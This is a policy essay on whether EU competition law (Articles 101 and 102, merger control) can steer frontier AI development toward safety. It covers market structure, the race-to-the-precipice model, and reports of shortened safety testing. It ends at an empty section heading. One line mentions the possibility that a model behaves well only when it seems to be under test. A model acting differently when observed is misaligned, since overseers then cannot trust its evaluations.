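# How EU competition law can steer AI development toward safety and public benefit

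## EU competition law and the companies that build AI

European Union competition law stops companies from weakening competition in the EU's internal market, the shared trading area of its member states. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Article 102 prohibits companies that dominate a market from abusing that position. The 2004 Merger Regulation lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, block a merger or attach conditions to it.

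The two articles date from the Treaty of Rome of 1957 and were not written with AI in mind, but they apply to AI developers for the same reason they apply to banks and cement makers. The researchers Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield have argued that the rules can also make AI development safer. Whether that is true depends partly on what the rules let an authority do and partly on which parts of the industry hold power.

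### The AI supply chain

A company that wants to train and sell a large AI model needs chips, computing capacity, data and a route to customers. The chips are mostly graphics processors, which carry out many calculations at once. Their leading designer is Nvidia, now the world's biggest company by market value (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*). Many developers rent their computing capacity from cloud companies. Amazon took 26% of the $168 billion spent worldwide on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026); SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, had 3% and Anthropic 2%. *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (Zheng, 2025) argues that established technology companies collect data most easily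 because they already have large user bases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in developing models, while Chinese companies are strongest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Applications reach the public largely through products that a few older companies own, such as Google's and Apple's phone software, Microsoft's office programs and Meta's messaging services.

Some of these companies work at several layers. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), a brief by staff of the Commission's competition department, gives the examples of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which each offer their own models, the cloud services beneath them and the applications on top. Smaller developers often form partnerships with such companies, as OpenAI did with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. A partnership can be the smaller company's only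 practical way to get enough computing power. It also makes that company dependent on its larger partner, and it may let the larger partner shut out rivals, which competition lawyers call foreclosure. Model developers can therefore compete fiercely while the companies above and below them face much less competition. Because competition law works market by market, it has to treat each layer separately.

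### Article 101: agreements between companies

Articles 101 and 102 bind only undertakings. An undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form or funding. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, gave that definition in *Höfner and Elser* (1991), where it applied the competition rules to a German public employment office. A developer that sells access to its models is therefore an undertaking even if it is a non-profit or a public benefit corporation. A government is not an undertaking when it regulates AI, and a treaty between governments is not an agreement between undertakings.

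Ellger (2012) explains in *Prohibition of Restrictive Agreements and Exemptions* that Article 101 TFEU has three parts. The first prohibits agreements that restrict competition and lists examples. It covers formal contracts, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that stops short of an agreement, as when rivals tell each other their pricing plans and then act on what they have heard. The second part makes a prohibited agreement void, so courts will not enforce it. The third exempts certain agreements whose benefits consumers share.

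An authority can establish a breach in two ways. Some agreements are so harmful by nature that the authority need not prove their effect on the market. Lawyers call these restrictions by object, and price-fixing between competitors is the standard example. An agreement between two frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability) on what to charge for access to their models would be one. For other agreements, the authority has to show actual or likely effects. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* lists examples that go well beyond prices, including agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A promise between rivals to hold back a more capable model looks, on its face, like a limit on technical development.

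Suppose a phone maker agrees with an AI developer to install only that developer's model on every new phone. The two companies do not compete with each other, and the deal may well give buyers a better phone, but it could still close off an important route to users for every other developer. The harm would depend on the phone maker's share of sales, the length of the contract and how easily owners could switch to another assistant. Kowalski and colleagues report that the Commission asked companies for information on whether agreements between large digital companies and device makers to pre-install AI models might harm competition. Such a request is an early step in gathering facts and does not accuse any company of wrongdoing.

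### Article 102: abuse of a dominant position

Article 102 governs what a dominant company does on its own, so a company can breach it without making an agreement with anyone else. Two or more companies can also hold a dominant position together. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), an authority first asks whether the company is dominant in a relevant market, then whether its conduct distorts competition, and then, if the company offers a defence, whether the conduct is objectively justified.

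The relevant market is the range of products and the geographical area within which sellers put real competitive pressure on one another. A common test is whether a small but lasting price rise, usually 5 to 10%, would drive away enough customers to be unprofitable. If enough businesses that pay for a frontier model would switch to an open-weight model after such a rise, both belong to the same market. If they would pay the higher price instead, the market is narrower. The test is misleading when a company already charges more than the competitive price, because customers may then be ready to switch to products that would be poor substitutes at a normal price. It also needs adapting for free AI assistants. For free products, the European Commission looks instead at measures such as the number of users or how intensively they use the service.

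Market power is the ability to profit from keeping prices above the competitive level for some time, or from keeping quality, variety or innovation below it. Companies have market power in varying degrees, and a company is dominant when it has enough to act to an appreciable extent independently of competitors, customers and consumers. A market share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, is by itself evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances. The European Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%, though still possible where competitors cannot expand their capacity or customers depend on the company.

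Amazon's 26% share of worldwide cloud spending, according to Synergy, is far from dominance. But Synergy's figures cover the whole industry, and an authority might define a smaller market, such as rented computing for training large models, or a purely European one, in which the shares could be quite different.

Several details of the guidelines bear directly on AI. In fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, a high market share is weaker evidence of dominance because it may soon disappear, unless it stays stable over the years. Where companies invest heavily in research, an authority may use research spending or patents to judge their position. A company can be dominant while losing money, which matters in an industry where, as Synergy's chief analyst told Haranas, many of the newer cloud providers will struggle to become profitable. The guidelines also list barriers that keep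 rivals out, most of which fit frontier AI fairly well: large capital requirements, the ability to recruit and keep talent, privileged access to inputs, and data that others cannot replicate.

It is lawful for a company to be dominant, and it may reach that position through skill and better products. A dominant company has a special responsibility not to distort competition. Abuses are broadly either exclusionary, meaning they drive out or hold back competitors, or exploitative, meaning they harm customers directly, for instance through excessive prices or unfair terms.

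Meta's treatment of rival AI assistants on WhatsApp is an example of alleged exclusion. The European Commission's competition chief, Ribera, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that WhatsApp users could for a time chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, as well as with Meta's own. In October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that banned the outside assistants from the interface through which businesses connect to WhatsApp. In March 2026 it let them back in for a fee, which the Commission provisionally considered to be the same ban in practice. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continued (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

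The Commission provisionally found that Meta has dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) since at least January 2023, and that it was using this position to harm competition in AI assistants. The Commission did not allege that Meta dominates the market for assistants. Article 102 can therefore affect an AI market that no one yet dominates, provided that a company dominates a neighbouring market.

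### The Merger Regulation

Under EU merger control, companies whose turnover exceeds certain thresholds must notify the Commission of a merger and wait for clearance before they complete it. The Commission assesses whether the merger would significantly impede effective competition. This requires a theory of harm, which is an account of how that particular merger would damage competition. The Commission can then clear the merger, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It has approved over 99% of past mergers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

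The largest current AI example is Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, the platform on which developers publish and download open AI models. Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion deal in September 2026 and expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). The worry is that Nvidia could steer developers who rely on Hugging Face towards its own chips and CUDA, the proprietary software that runs on them, rather than that the deal would remove a rival, since the two companies barely compete. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' hardware. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) recounts that ten civil society organisations were unconvinced and asked European authorities to investigate.

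The Commission may not have the power to review the deal. The usual threshold requires at least two of the companies to have EU turnover above €250 million each, and Bologa puts Hugging Face's worldwide revenue at only $150 million a year. Because the threshold counts sales, a young AI company can be worth billions and still fall below it. The Commission did review Nvidia's earlier purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai, which fell below the threshold, and Nvidia challenged its power to do so in court. The EU courts are due to rule in December 2026.

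### Who enforces the rules

The Commission investigates suspected breaches of Articles 101 and 102, decides whether a breach took place and sets the fine. The member states' competition authorities apply the same two articles. France's authority, for example, has run its own long investigation of Nvidia, which was almost complete in July 2026 according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission handles mergers above the EU size thresholds, and national authorities generally handle the rest under their own laws.

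A company can challenge a Commission decision before the General Court and then, on points of law, before the Court of Justice. National courts also apply the two articles. They can award damages to companies or consumers harmed by a breach, and they can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the rules. Judges therefore ultimately decide what the articles mean. The Commission's 2026 guidelines bind only the Commission, as Finland's competition authority (KKV) points out in *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse*, though national authorities and courts may use them for guidance.

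The Commission can fine an undertaking that breaches Article 101 or 102 up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. The same ceiling applies to a company that disobeys an order for interim measures or completes a merger without clearance. An undertaking can include a parent company and its subsidiaries, so the ceiling can be based on the turnover of a whole corporate group. If a company continues to disobey, the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

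Fines usually stay well below the ceiling. In the largest recent case, the Commission fined Google $3.3 billion (JD Supra, *Antitrust Authorities Target Both Exploitative And Exclusionary Abuses Of Dominance*) for favouring its own services in advertising technology. Google's cloud business alone took in more than nine times that amount in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why the rules reach American and Chinese developers

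Most frontier AI developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, but EU competition law can still apply to them. In the 1988 *Wood Pulp* case, producers from several countries outside what was then the European Community had coordinated the prices they charged customers inside it. The Court of Justice held that the law applied because the producers had implemented their agreement by selling in the Community. Otherwise, companies could escape the law by meeting abroad.

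A second basis for jurisdiction is a foreseeable, immediate and substantial effect in the EU. In *Gencor* (1999) the EU's lower court applied this test when it upheld the Commission's power to prohibit a merger of platinum businesses in South Africa. The Court of Justice accepted the same test for Article 102 in *Intel* (2017). That case is relevant to AI hardware because it concerned, among other things, Intel's arrangements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, for processors delivered in China. The Court considered Intel's strategy as a whole, which was to keep computers with a rival's processors off the market, including in Europe, and agreed that the Commission had jurisdiction. It sent the case back to the lower court on other grounds.

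An American developer that sells subscriptions in Germany plainly implements its terms of sale in the EU, as does a Chinese developer that offers a paid service to French businesses. The effects test matters more for conduct further away, such as an agreement in California between two developers to delay a product that both would otherwise have sold in Europe. The conduct must also be capable of appreciably affecting trade between member states, but this is rarely difficult to show for a service sold across the EU. An authority with jurisdiction must still obtain evidence and collect its fine, which is easier when a company has staff, customers and assets in Europe.

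### The Digital Markets Act and the AI Act

Two newer laws apply alongside the competition rules. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 regulation, imposes duties on large platforms that the Commission designates as gatekeepers. The Commission does not have to prove dominance or harm to competition before those duties apply.

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These duties depend on a system's uses and risks or a model's capabilities, so a developer with very little market share can face strict obligations. The European Commission notes that it can still penalise conduct under Article 102 even if that conduct complies with another law.

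## The argument that competition law can make AI safer

In *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Hua and Belfield argue that EU competition law can significantly influence AI development and help make it "safe and beneficial". They add that the law could also hinder other aims of AI governance. Belfield made both claims in a 2022 talk in San Francisco, summarised by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies catastrophic risks.

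Most of the essay is about effective enforceability, meaning how well competition law would achieve its own aims if AI became far more capable or advanced far faster. But an authority could achieve those aims completely, with open markets and low prices, while AI became more dangerous. To conclude that enforcement makes AI safer, one has to accept four premises:

1. EU competition law applies to frontier developers.
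2. Its application changes what they build, who controls the inputs they need and whom they may cooperate with.
3. Those changes make AI safer or more dangerous in ways that an authority can foresee.
4. Authorities have the legal power and the competence to act on what they foresee.

Private developers that sell in Europe plainly fall under EU competition law, but the law is harder to apply to states. Hua and Belfield point out that a developer linked to a state may claim sovereign immunity, although immunity does not cover commercial acts. If such a developer sold subscriptions to the public and also built models for a defence ministry, it might answer to the Commission only for the subscriptions.

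### What a competition decision changes

Competition law acts on developers in four ways. It forbids some conduct, as when the Commission prohibits a merger. It permits other conduct, including agreements that qualify for exemption under Article 101. Clear permission can matter as much as a ban, because a company that fears a fine may stay out of a lawful joint safety project. The law also imposes conditions, such as requiring a buyer to sell a business or promise to keep supplying rivals before a deal can go ahead. Finally, the law deters some conduct. Deterrence probably affects more conduct than the other three combined, but it is very hard to measure because it consists of deals nobody proposed and clauses lawyers removed from drafts.

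Competition law affects safety indirectly, by changing the market in which developers decide how careful to be. It does not let the Commission order a developer to test a model for longer simply because the model is dangerous. A small developer that recklessly releases a dangerous product on its own initiative does not breach Article 101 or Article 102 by doing so.

A change in the market can affect the speed of innovation, its direction or the distribution of its gains, and it may affect one more than the others. The order that made Meta reopen WhatsApp to outside assistants mainly affected distribution. More companies can now reach WhatsApp's users, but the order has little effect on how quickly anyone trains a more capable model. Cheaper chips for every developer would probably speed up innovation. Direction means what engineers work on, such as more autonomous agents or better tools for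 checking them. Distribution matters a great deal to what Hua and Belfield mean by "beneficial". Safety depends more on speed and direction, since faster progress leaves less time to find faults.

There is some evidence that whoever controls the inputs to AI development influences its direction. The Future of Life Institute's *Competition in Generative AI* (2024), a submission to the Commission from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Meta and Google fund or own the main software frameworks for building models. Engineers who use those frameworks learn to work in ways that suit the two companies' products. European firms that adapt an American model cannot undo its developer's choices of data and design. AI Now Institute's *Europe Needs an EC Led AI Plan for the People* (2024) goes further and calls the AI value chain "a planned sphere" in which the largest technology companies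 dictate what everyone else develops.

That description fits chips and cloud computing better than it fits models. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" in August 2026. He saw bigger risks in the chips, power and construction that developers need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, an authority that opens up the supply of chips will intensify already fierce competition among developers. In their essay, Hua and Belfield say little about whether that would be good for safety, which is the hardest part of their argument.

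### The case that concentration is the danger

One worry is the concentration of power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly in September 2026 that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", as Hendrix reported in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (2026). MLex (2026) quotes Ribera as saying in June that economic, technological and informational power increasingly lies in "the very same few hands", and that AI is accelerating the trend. If only one company had a system of a certain capability, its executives could decide whom to serve and on what terms, and customers who objected would have no alternative. Hua and Belfield observe that a monopolist is in some ways easier for an authority to pursue, because its market power is easier to prove, but they warn that such concentrated wealth and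 control could also weaken enforcement.

A second worry is that a flaw in one widely used model would reach every product built on it at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute argues that general-purpose models could become infrastructure for the whole economy, and notes that 92% of Fortune 500 companies were using GPT-4 as a platform by early 2024. If several independent models were in use, a hospital or a bank could switch from a faulty one to another.

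Variety helps less if rival models share the same flaw, which is fairly likely when developers train on similar data with similar methods. It also does not protect against a failure so severe that a single model could cause a catastrophe. If each developer independently has a 2% chance per year of releasing such a model, having five developers instead of one raises the yearly risk from 2% to nearly 10%. Having more developers therefore protects society against the failure of a system everyone depends on, but raises the risk of a disaster that any one developer could cause.

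A third concern is regulatory capture, in which companies gain undue influence over the officials who are supposed to supervise them. Fortunato (2026), in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, describes a "mutual capture" in the United States, where the government's AI strategy ties it to a few private firms that answer to their shareholders. The Future of Life Institute gives a European example. During negotiations over the AI Act, the French government wanted models to count as a systemic risk above 10^26 training operations rather than 10^25, partly because it was concerned that Mistral, the leading French developer, would otherwise cross the threshold within a year. Mistral later made a deal with Microsoft for investment and access to its supercomputers.

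The example slightly complicates the case against concentration. Mistral was a challenger with a small market share, and it had political support because it was the local alternative to the large American companies. Breaking up concentrated markets might produce more such national champions, each with a government that wants to exempt it from safety rules.

The institute's point about outside scrutiny is stronger. It reports that industry produced 32 leading models in 2022 and universities produced three, so academics who want to study systemic risks or ways to reduce them have little access to the most advanced systems. More competition between companies would not automatically give researchers access, though cheaper computing might.

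In a joint submission to the Commission, hosted by the AI Now Institute, a coalition of civil society organisations also blames concentration for the race. It says that "extreme scale and narrow commercial self-interest" are driving a race to the bottom in which companies deploy models that violate privacy and spread false and extreme material. The cause could well be a handful of very rich companies, each able to spend almost whatever it takes to chase the others. It cannot be a monopoly in the strict sense, because a monopolist has no rivals to race.

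But the coalition also complains that partnerships between large technology companies and startups weaken both sides' incentive to compete. The smaller partner risks losing its funding and computing power if it competes too hard, and the larger one does not want to damage its investment. Competition lawyers would consider this weaker competition harmful, though anyone who thinks that rivalry leads developers to cut corners on safety might welcome it.

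Ribera gave a speech entitled "Building a democratic, competitive and sustainable future for artificial intelligence" at Fordham University in New York on 17 September 2026. She argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to the title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. She said that traditional enforcement had sometimes come late in digital markets, so the EU also needs rules that apply in advance, such as the DMA. According to the extract published by the European Commission, a main aim of her time in office has been to stop large technology companies from "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI".

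A policy that prevents the owners of phones, search engines and messaging services from choosing which AI everyone uses could do a good deal to limit concentrated power. It has much less to do with how carefully a frontier developer tests its next model. It may even intensify the race between developers, since an independent developer that can reach billions of users has more to gain from being first.

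### The case that rivalry is the danger

Making AI safe takes time and money. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, write that a careful developer has to pay for better data, testing, research into social effects and sometimes new technical work to make a system reliable. It may also have to delay a release or abandon a product. They argue that delay can cost the most, because the first company to market can win customers who later find it costly to switch, and can secure scarce chips and staff before its rivals.

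Each developer might therefore prefer a world in which all of them are careful, and still cut corners because it expects the others to. Economists call this a collective action problem. Hendrix reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI might move too fast for people to follow. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called that same month for a slowdown and for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Both men have experienced this pressure themselves, but they also lead two of the companies that would profit most if new rivals found it harder to catch up.

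Askell and colleagues say that the argument depends on the first mover having a real advantage. In many industries latecomers do better, because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. If the same is true of AI, developers gain less from speed and have less reason to sacrifice safety for it.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman expressed the argument as a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

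A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If all teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*, and each victory that it takes from a rival is worth *es* to it. In return, it accepts a slightly more dangerous AI in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

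*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if the result is above 1.

If *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams each choose *s* = 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, and there is no risk of disaster. Five teams each choose *s* = 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, and the risk is 60%. The risk is higher with five teams because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous, not because the teams are more reckless by temperament.

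Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a distance *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning in this way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, and the safest level that the leader can sustain is

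*s* = *Δ*/*e*,

again with a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. It then chooses *s* = *c*/(1 − *e* + *en*), so more capable teams are more careful. Averaged over all possible capabilities, still with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risks are as follows.

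| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In every row, a disaster is more likely with five teams than with two, but the model does not always give that result. If enmity is only 0.05 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 37% with two teams to 31% with five. A larger field is more likely to include one very capable team, which can take more precautions and still win.

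Competition policy could change several of these quantities at once. Blocking a merger between two developers keeps *n* higher, and giving a struggling developer access to computing power may reduce the leader's advantage *Δ*. In the model, both changes usually increase the danger. But competition law can also lower *e* by preventing the winner in one market from taking over neighbouring ones. A developer that expects to stay in business after a rival succeeds has less reason to take risks. If *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the race between five uninformed teams, the risk drops from 60% to 20%. The distribution of the gains from AI can therefore affect safety, which Hua and Belfield could use to support their thesis.

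These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one finish line, while Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a perpetual race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. The model also leaves out customers and courts, and it assumes that safety work only slows companies down. In practice, an unreliable AI system can take longer to turn into a product, and some safety research makes AI systems more useful.

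### When markets reward safety

Rivalry could make AI safer mainly through customers' choices. Askell and colleagues base this argument on the economics of product safety. In their account, companies know how safe their products are, and buyers know too, either before they buy or because they see the harm afterwards. Buyers then avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, and companies with bad reputations lose sales. Fines and lawsuits add to the pressure. Under perfect conditions, competing companies would invest exactly as much in safety as society would want.

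How closely real AI markets resemble this depends first on whether buyers can observe safety. A software company will notice if its coding agent deletes files and can switch to another supplier, so competition should improve that sort of reliability. But the company has almost no way to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves well only when it seems to be under test. Askell and colleagues compare the problem to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot evaluate. The problem is probably worse for AI, because even developers struggle to explain why a neural network produces a particular answer.

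Buyers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. For the most serious AI risks, nearly all the potential victims have no part in the transaction, and some customers will prefer the more dangerous product because it refuses fewer requests. More competition for those customers increases the danger unless liability or regulation forces developers to bear the cost.

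Regulation can change this by requiring the same precautions from everyone, so that no developer loses ground by taking them. Constantin points out that much of what Amodei asked for in September 2026 had been law in Europe since August 2025. Where such rules work, an authority can encourage competition with less fear of a race to the bottom, because developers can't gain an advantage by skipping tests. The safety effect of a competition decision therefore depends heavily on how well a different law, enforced by different officials, works.

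The two cases conflict most over the distance between rivals. Askell and colleagues note that the further ahead the front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed, which agrees with the formula *s* = *Δ*/*e*. They also note that perpetual races tend to end with one entrenched leader. Someone who fears a race would therefore see a comfortable lead for one company as the safest position, while someone who fears concentrated power would see it as the most dangerous. An authority cannot settle this conflict by collecting better market data, because the disagreement is partly about which catastrophe is more likely.

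An authority can still foresee some effects. If a dominant company prevents customers from switching to a more reliable product, ending that conduct should improve safety in ways that customers care about. If a remedy brings a third developer level with two close rivals at the frontier, and the main danger is to outsiders, there is good reason to expect more risk. Many real cases will fall between these two, improving one kind of safety and reducing another. The third premise therefore holds for particular decisions about particular risks, but not as a general claim that more competition makes AI safer. Hua and Belfield need only the narrower version, provided that authorities can tell the cases apart.

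### Has competition shortened safety testing?

The most direct evidence concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now had days instead of months to evaluate new models. The sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

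That reply may be partly right, since an automated test can do in an hour what once took a team a week. It is less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, because people tend to find those by spending a long time with a model.

Developers have also made their safety policies depend on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly and to ensure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise in its safety policy to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense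 while competitors were pressing ahead.

All this is good evidence that competition is a factor in safety decisions at two leading developers, but weaker evidence about what competition law should do. Nobody has compared testing times in parts of the industry with more and fewer competitors, and a developer with no close rivals might also cut testing short, to please investors or because its customers could not leave.

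### Who should decide

Even if an authority could foresee the effect on safety, it might not have the right to act on it. At a conference in Berlin in March 2026, Ribera said that competition enforcement can complement political priorities but that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs", according to the European Commission's extract. Ferguson is even more sceptical of European ambitions. MLex reports that he attacked the EU's rules for digital gatekeepers in a speech in Hungary in the spring of 2026 and warned that misguided use of competition law can "make things worse for everyone".

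The two officials disagree about how dangerous large companies are, but both remarks are a problem for the fourth premise. Suppose the Commission concluded that a merger between two frontier developers would raise prices but also slow a dangerous race. Choosing between lower prices and a lower risk of disaster looks very much like the kind of trade-off Ribera would leave to parliaments. The Commission could make the choice itself only if existing law already allowed it to take safety into account, perhaps as an aspect of product quality.

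## Whether safety may count in a competition case

Suppose one developer has made 60% of sales of frontier models to European businesses for several years, and is therefore dominant. It cuts safety testing from six months to three weeks to release its next model sooner. The danger alone would not breach competition law, so the European Commission would have to show that the cut is part of an abuse of dominance. It could try to do so by treating safety as an aspect of quality, by relying on a breach of another law, by appealing to the general aims of the EU Treaties, or by taking a precautionary view of the evidence. If the developer were buying another company, national governments could also act to protect public security.

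### Safety as part of product quality

Companies compete on quality as well as price, and an abuse of dominance can cause harm by making quality worse. The European Commission's 2026 guidelines on Article 102 define quality as "all aspects of the quality of a product", including durability, reliability of supply, and the protection of security and privacy. The definition does not mention accidents or misuse, but it is broad enough to cover protection against them.

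Privacy provides a precedent for considering safety in a competition case. When the Commission reviewed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn in 2016, it treated privacy as something on which professional networks compete. It noted that the German network XING seemed to protect its users' privacy better than LinkedIn did, and worried that people would lose that choice if the merger marginalised XING.

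An authority can assess a loss of quality by adapting the price test that it uses to define markets. It asks how many customers would leave if the product became slightly but lastingly worse, rather than more expensive. A 5% fall in safety has no clear meaning, but in *Google Android* (2022) the General Court accepted this kind of test without a precise figure for the deterioration. The authority then compares the product with what customers would probably have had without the abuse. For an AI model, it could look at earlier versions, rival models, incident records and internal documents. An email in which a manager approves shorter testing because customers have nowhere else to go would be very useful evidence.

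Even a clear fall in quality is not an abuse by itself. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* explains that exclusionary conduct is abusive only if it departs from "competition on the merits", meaning ordinary rivalry through better or cheaper products, and is capable of shutting out competitors. A company that merely makes its product worse usually helps its rivals. The case would be stronger if the developer had first used exclusive contracts to keep a rival's more carefully tested model away from customers and then cut its own testing. The contracts would be the abuse, and the loss of safety would be part of the harm. The Commission could also argue that the developer exploits its customers by supplying a less safe model on unfair terms, but there is little precedent for that.

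An authority can more easily show that a model has become less safe, and that this is a loss of quality, when customers can observe the change. For example, it can count complaints about an unreliable model and the customers who switch. If the shorter testing misses a hidden danger, such as help with designing a pathogen, a survey of customers would show no loss of quality. Outside experts could show that the model is less safe, but not that customers consider this when choosing a model. Published test results would help somewhat, because businesses could then compare suppliers.

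Publication helps people who never use the product much less. The Commission's guidelines define "consumers" as the direct and indirect users of the affected product, from manufacturers that build it into their own goods to the final buyer. That definition does not cover someone who falls ill because a stranger misused a model. The guidelines also mention detriment to the public interest, but only where it results from distorted competition. Treating safety as part of quality therefore covers faults that customers have reason to care about but leaves out most catastrophic risks.

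### Breach of another law as evidence of abuse

If the developer's customers cannot see the danger, the Commission might point to a safety law that the developer has broken. The leading case for this argument is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, which began with a 2019 decision by the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had over 95% of the daily users of private social networks in Germany (Van de Waerdt, 2023, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*). It combined their activity on the network with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites that carried its "Like" and "Share" buttons. The authority found that users had not validly consented to this under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because they could use the network only if they accepted all of it.

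The Bundeskartellamt then had to connect the breach to competition. It reasoned that the extra data improved Facebook's targeted advertising and made it harder for new networks to enter the market. Facebook had gained this advantage by collecting data illegally, so it was unavailable to rivals that obeyed the law.

In July 2023, answering a question from a German court, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR where this is necessary to establish an abuse of a dominant position (Case C-252/21). The Court said such a breach could be "a vital clue" to whether a company has departed from normal competition. It reasoned that personal data had become so important to competition between digital companies that leaving out the privacy rules would ignore economic reality.

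The competition authority must cooperate with the privacy regulators. It cannot depart from a decision they have already made about the same or similar terms. It must consult them if it is unsure what such a decision covers, if they are examining the terms at the same time, or if they have not examined the terms and it suspects a breach. It can continue its investigation if they raise no objection or fail to reply within a reasonable time. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) doubted this duty would be particularly effective in practice.

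A breach of another law is not automatically an abuse. Brook and Eben (2023), in *Another Missed Opportunity?*, explain that the Bundeskartellamt relied on German case law about unfair terms. Under that case law, once an authority has shown that the terms result from market power and break privacy law, it need not separately assess their effect on competition. The Court of Justice did not adopt this reasoning for EU law. It treated the breach as one circumstance among several and left open how much weight it carries.

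In *Regulation as an input in abuse analysis under Article 102 TFEU*, Ban (2026) worries that authorities could turn almost any offence into an abuse of dominance. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Niamh Dunne, in which a courier company gains an advantage by making its drivers break the speed limit. That is illegal, but it seems odd to call it an abuse of dominance. Ban proposes a "reality check" under which the authority would need a theory of harm that does not depend on the other breach, and would have to show the kind of harm that Article 102 is meant to prevent.

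### Would the *Meta* reasoning apply to the AI Act?

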